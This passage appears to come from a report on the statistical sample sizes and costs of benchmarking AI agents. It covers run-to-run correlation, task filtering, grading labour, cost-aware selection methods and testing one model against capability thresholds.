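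AutoformBench is an even clearer case for running each task once. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each on 72 of its theorems. Each model had the same outcome on all three runs for 69 of the 72. That implies a correlation of about 0.94 between runs on the same theorem, so three runs give only as much information as 1.04 independent runs. The agents could check their proofs and try again within a run, which probably removed much of the luck.

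A team may also save money by dropping tasks that don't separate the models. All nine models solved 129 of the AutoformBench theorems and none solved 59, so 55 percent of the benchmark had no effect on the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* put the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, keeping only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents passed cuts such costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking. But this filter removes tasks that every earlier model failed, and a new model's main advantage may lie in those tasks.

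### What developers and outside evaluators report

Developers often compare models using scores from different laboratories. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 averages its coding scores over five trials but takes competitors' scores from their published cards. Those scores may come from tests with different harnesses and limits, and readers can't compare the models task by task from average scores alone.

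Some outside evaluators publish intervals. Weston and colleagues ran nine models three times on each of 93 tasks and gave 95 percent intervals for the paired differences. They could tell that Fable 5.2 did better than Astra on tasks where the simulator lacked some of the physics, because Fable's score was 1.9 times better, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7.

The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 1,853 on its GDPval-AA benchmark and Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1,824. On the benchmark's Elo scale, a 29-point lead means winning about 54 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Confirming a lead of that size takes at least 770 comparisons. The published intervals for the two ratings overlap and aren't enough to name a winner, though the overlap doesn't prove that the lead is due to chance.

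Outside evaluators also run short of time. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. It fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or cause it to skip some releases. A team that relied on these estimates might have none for one of its five candidates.

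Running agents in parallel solves part of the problem. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut evaluations from weeks to hours. With 100 agents running at once, 4,770 three-hour runs take six days, and the same number of 12-hour runs takes 24 days. Detecting a 2-point gap with 12-hour runs would take five months. GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2, so the developer of the winning model could easily have replaced it before a test that long ended.

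Providers may not allow 100 runs at once. Starace and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet but couldn't finish the experiments because of Anthropic's request limits. An evaluator with brief access before a release therefore needs a high request limit as well as money.

### Expert labour

Human grading makes it impractical to detect even a 5-point gap on long tasks. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt to reproduce a paper. At 20 hours each, grading 4,770 attempts would take about 95,000 hours, or 53 years of full-time work for one person.

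Their automated grader, built on o3-mini, replaces this work for $66 per attempt. Its F1 score against human marks on individual requirements was 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement. A grader built on the larger model o1 cost $830 and scored 0.84, so most teams would do better to spend the extra $764 on another attempt. Neither score measures whether the grader favours one model over another, which matters more for choosing between models. Having experts check a tenth of the attempts for such bias would still take more than five person-years.

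Writing the tasks is also slow. PaperBench's researchers worked with an author of each paper to write its grading scheme, which took several weeks per paper. With equal rotation and 0-or-1 scores, finding the best of five models when it leads by 5 points requires at least 1,060 different tasks. At two weeks per task, one person would need about 40 years to write them. Sharing tasks between models and giving partial marks could reduce the number several times over, but it would still be far above PaperBench's 20.

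PaperBench's 20 papers are enough to distinguish models whose scores on those papers are far apart. Over three runs per paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0 percent and o1 scored 13.2 percent, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.3 points. Errors that small appear to reflect only the variation between repeated runs, not the larger uncertainty about how the two models would do on other papers.

### When models differ in price

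The calculations so far assume that every model costs the same to run, but one candidate may cost many times as much as another. When two models have equal variances and are run on separate tasks, a team minimizes the total cost of comparing them by running each model a number of times inversely proportional to the square root of its price per run.

An evaluator can save money by running the cheaper of two agents more often. In Kapoor and colleagues' results on Online Mind2Web, an agent built on GPT-5 completed 42 percent of tasks for $171, and one built on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40 percent for $1,577. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so a run of one task cost $0.57 with the first agent and $5.26 with the second. Confirming a 2-point gap would cost at least $37,400 if both agents were run equally often. Running the cheaper agent three times as often as the other would lower that minimum to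 $29,800, a saving of 20 percent.

A team choosing between these two agents has little reason to spend either amount. The agent that seems better also costs a ninth as much, so the team only needs to know whether the expensive one could be better by enough to justify its price. After 300 runs of each, it already seems unlikely that the expensive agent leads by more than about 5 points.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, adapt Track-and-Stop to pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each comparison costs the price of both answers. The best model is the one that beats every other more than half the time. (Other models may beat one another in a circle. In one set of human votes, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat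 Gemini 2.0 Flash.)

To exclude a model, the procedure needs to show only that it loses to some other model, and that doesn't have to be the best one. Gharat and colleagues prove that the expected cost of any δ-correct procedure is at least

ln(1/(4δ)) × Σₘ minₙ [(cₘ + cₙ)/kl(pₘₙ, ½)].

The sum runs over every model m except the best, and n ranges over the models that beat m. Here c is the price of an answer, and pₘₙ is the probability that m beats n.

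Suppose model 1 beats model 2 in 63 percent of comparisons and model 3 in 65 percent, and model 2 beats model 3 in 60 percent. If all answers cost the same, the cheapest plan compares model 1 with each of the others. If an answer from model 1 costs $19 and answers from the others cost $1 each, it is cheaper to rule out model 3 by comparing it with model 2. Ruling it out this way takes 2.3 times as many comparisons, but each costs $2 instead of $20. By the formula, the total cost of the evaluation falls by a third. This second plan is cheaper whenever an answer from model 1 costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one from the others.

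The savings on real data were much smaller. On four sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, taking prices into account cut the cost by 2.4 to 5.9 percent compared with ignoring them. Replacing the stopping rule with one based on confidence intervals cut average costs by a further 4 to 48 percent, so the choice of stopping rule again mattered more than how the procedure divided its runs. These tests used an error probability of one in ten billion. Gharat and colleagues' procedure names a wrong model with probability at most δ, and its cost approaches the lower bound as δ shrinks to zero. Both guarantees require that one model beats all the others.

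GittinsEval, the cost-aware method introduced earlier, does not guarantee a limit on the error probability. Xie and colleagues initially estimate each model's score at about 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a model gets 6 of its first 8 questions right, the estimate rises to 64 percent and the standard deviation falls to 13 points. The model's Gittins index is this estimate plus an allowance for what more testing might reveal. The allowance is smaller when testing costs more. If the program has to recommend a model before it finishes, it subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate to keep a lucky start on a few questions from deciding the choice. The model in this example would then count as 51 percent.

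How soon the program stops depends on λ, a number that converts cost into points of score. With the λ Xie and colleagues chose, it typically stopped after spending 1 to 10 percent of the cost of a full evaluation. In their experiments where every question cost the same, 100 questions counted as much as one point. The team in the tolerance example would lose $10,000 per point and pays 50 cents per run, so it should be willing to pay for 20,000 runs to gain a point. It would need to set λ 200 times lower and would test for much longer. Xie and colleagues also assume a fixed price per question for each model, but the cost of agent runs can vary greatly from task to task.

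The cost of running the chosen model may matter more than the cost of testing it. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) studies software agents and sets separate limits on the money spent comparing them and the running cost of the chosen agent. Each method spends between 1 and 25 percent of the cost of a full evaluation, then recommends the agent with the highest estimated accuracy among those whose estimated running cost is below the limit. The running cost estimate is an average over the tasks tried so far, so it is uncertain, and an agent close to the limit may take many runs to accept or exclude.

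### One model against a limit

Developers often have a single new model to judge, which they compare with a threshold instead of with rivals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability and that OpenAI had strengthened its protections before release.

Testing one model against a fixed limit takes far fewer runs than finding the best model. When scores are near 50 percent, showing that a model is 5 points above or below the limit takes at least 530 runs, compared with 4,770 for finding the best of five. At the per-run costs used above, 530 runs cost $980 at the leaderboard's average, $22,000 on AutoformBench and $247,000 on PaperBench.

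A threshold may instead depend on whether a model can do something at all, such as find and exploit an unknown security flaw. One verified success is then enough to show that it can, and a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time needs 20 attempts on average to produce one. Ruling the ability out is much more expensive. Showing that the success rate is below 1 percent takes 299 failures in a row, which cost $12,000 at AutoformBench's price per run and $139,000 at PaperBench's. The failures are evidence of inability only if the agent had enough resources to succeed. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

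Developers also use an earlier model as the standard. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 rates its overall alignment risk as very low, partly because the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed, and shows no new concerning alignment properties. If the team has to measure both models, showing that the new one is 5 points weaker takes at least 2,120 runs instead of 530. Reusing the older model's recorded score halves the 2,120, but only works if the harness, token limit and tasks are the same. The team must still account for the old score's margin of error.
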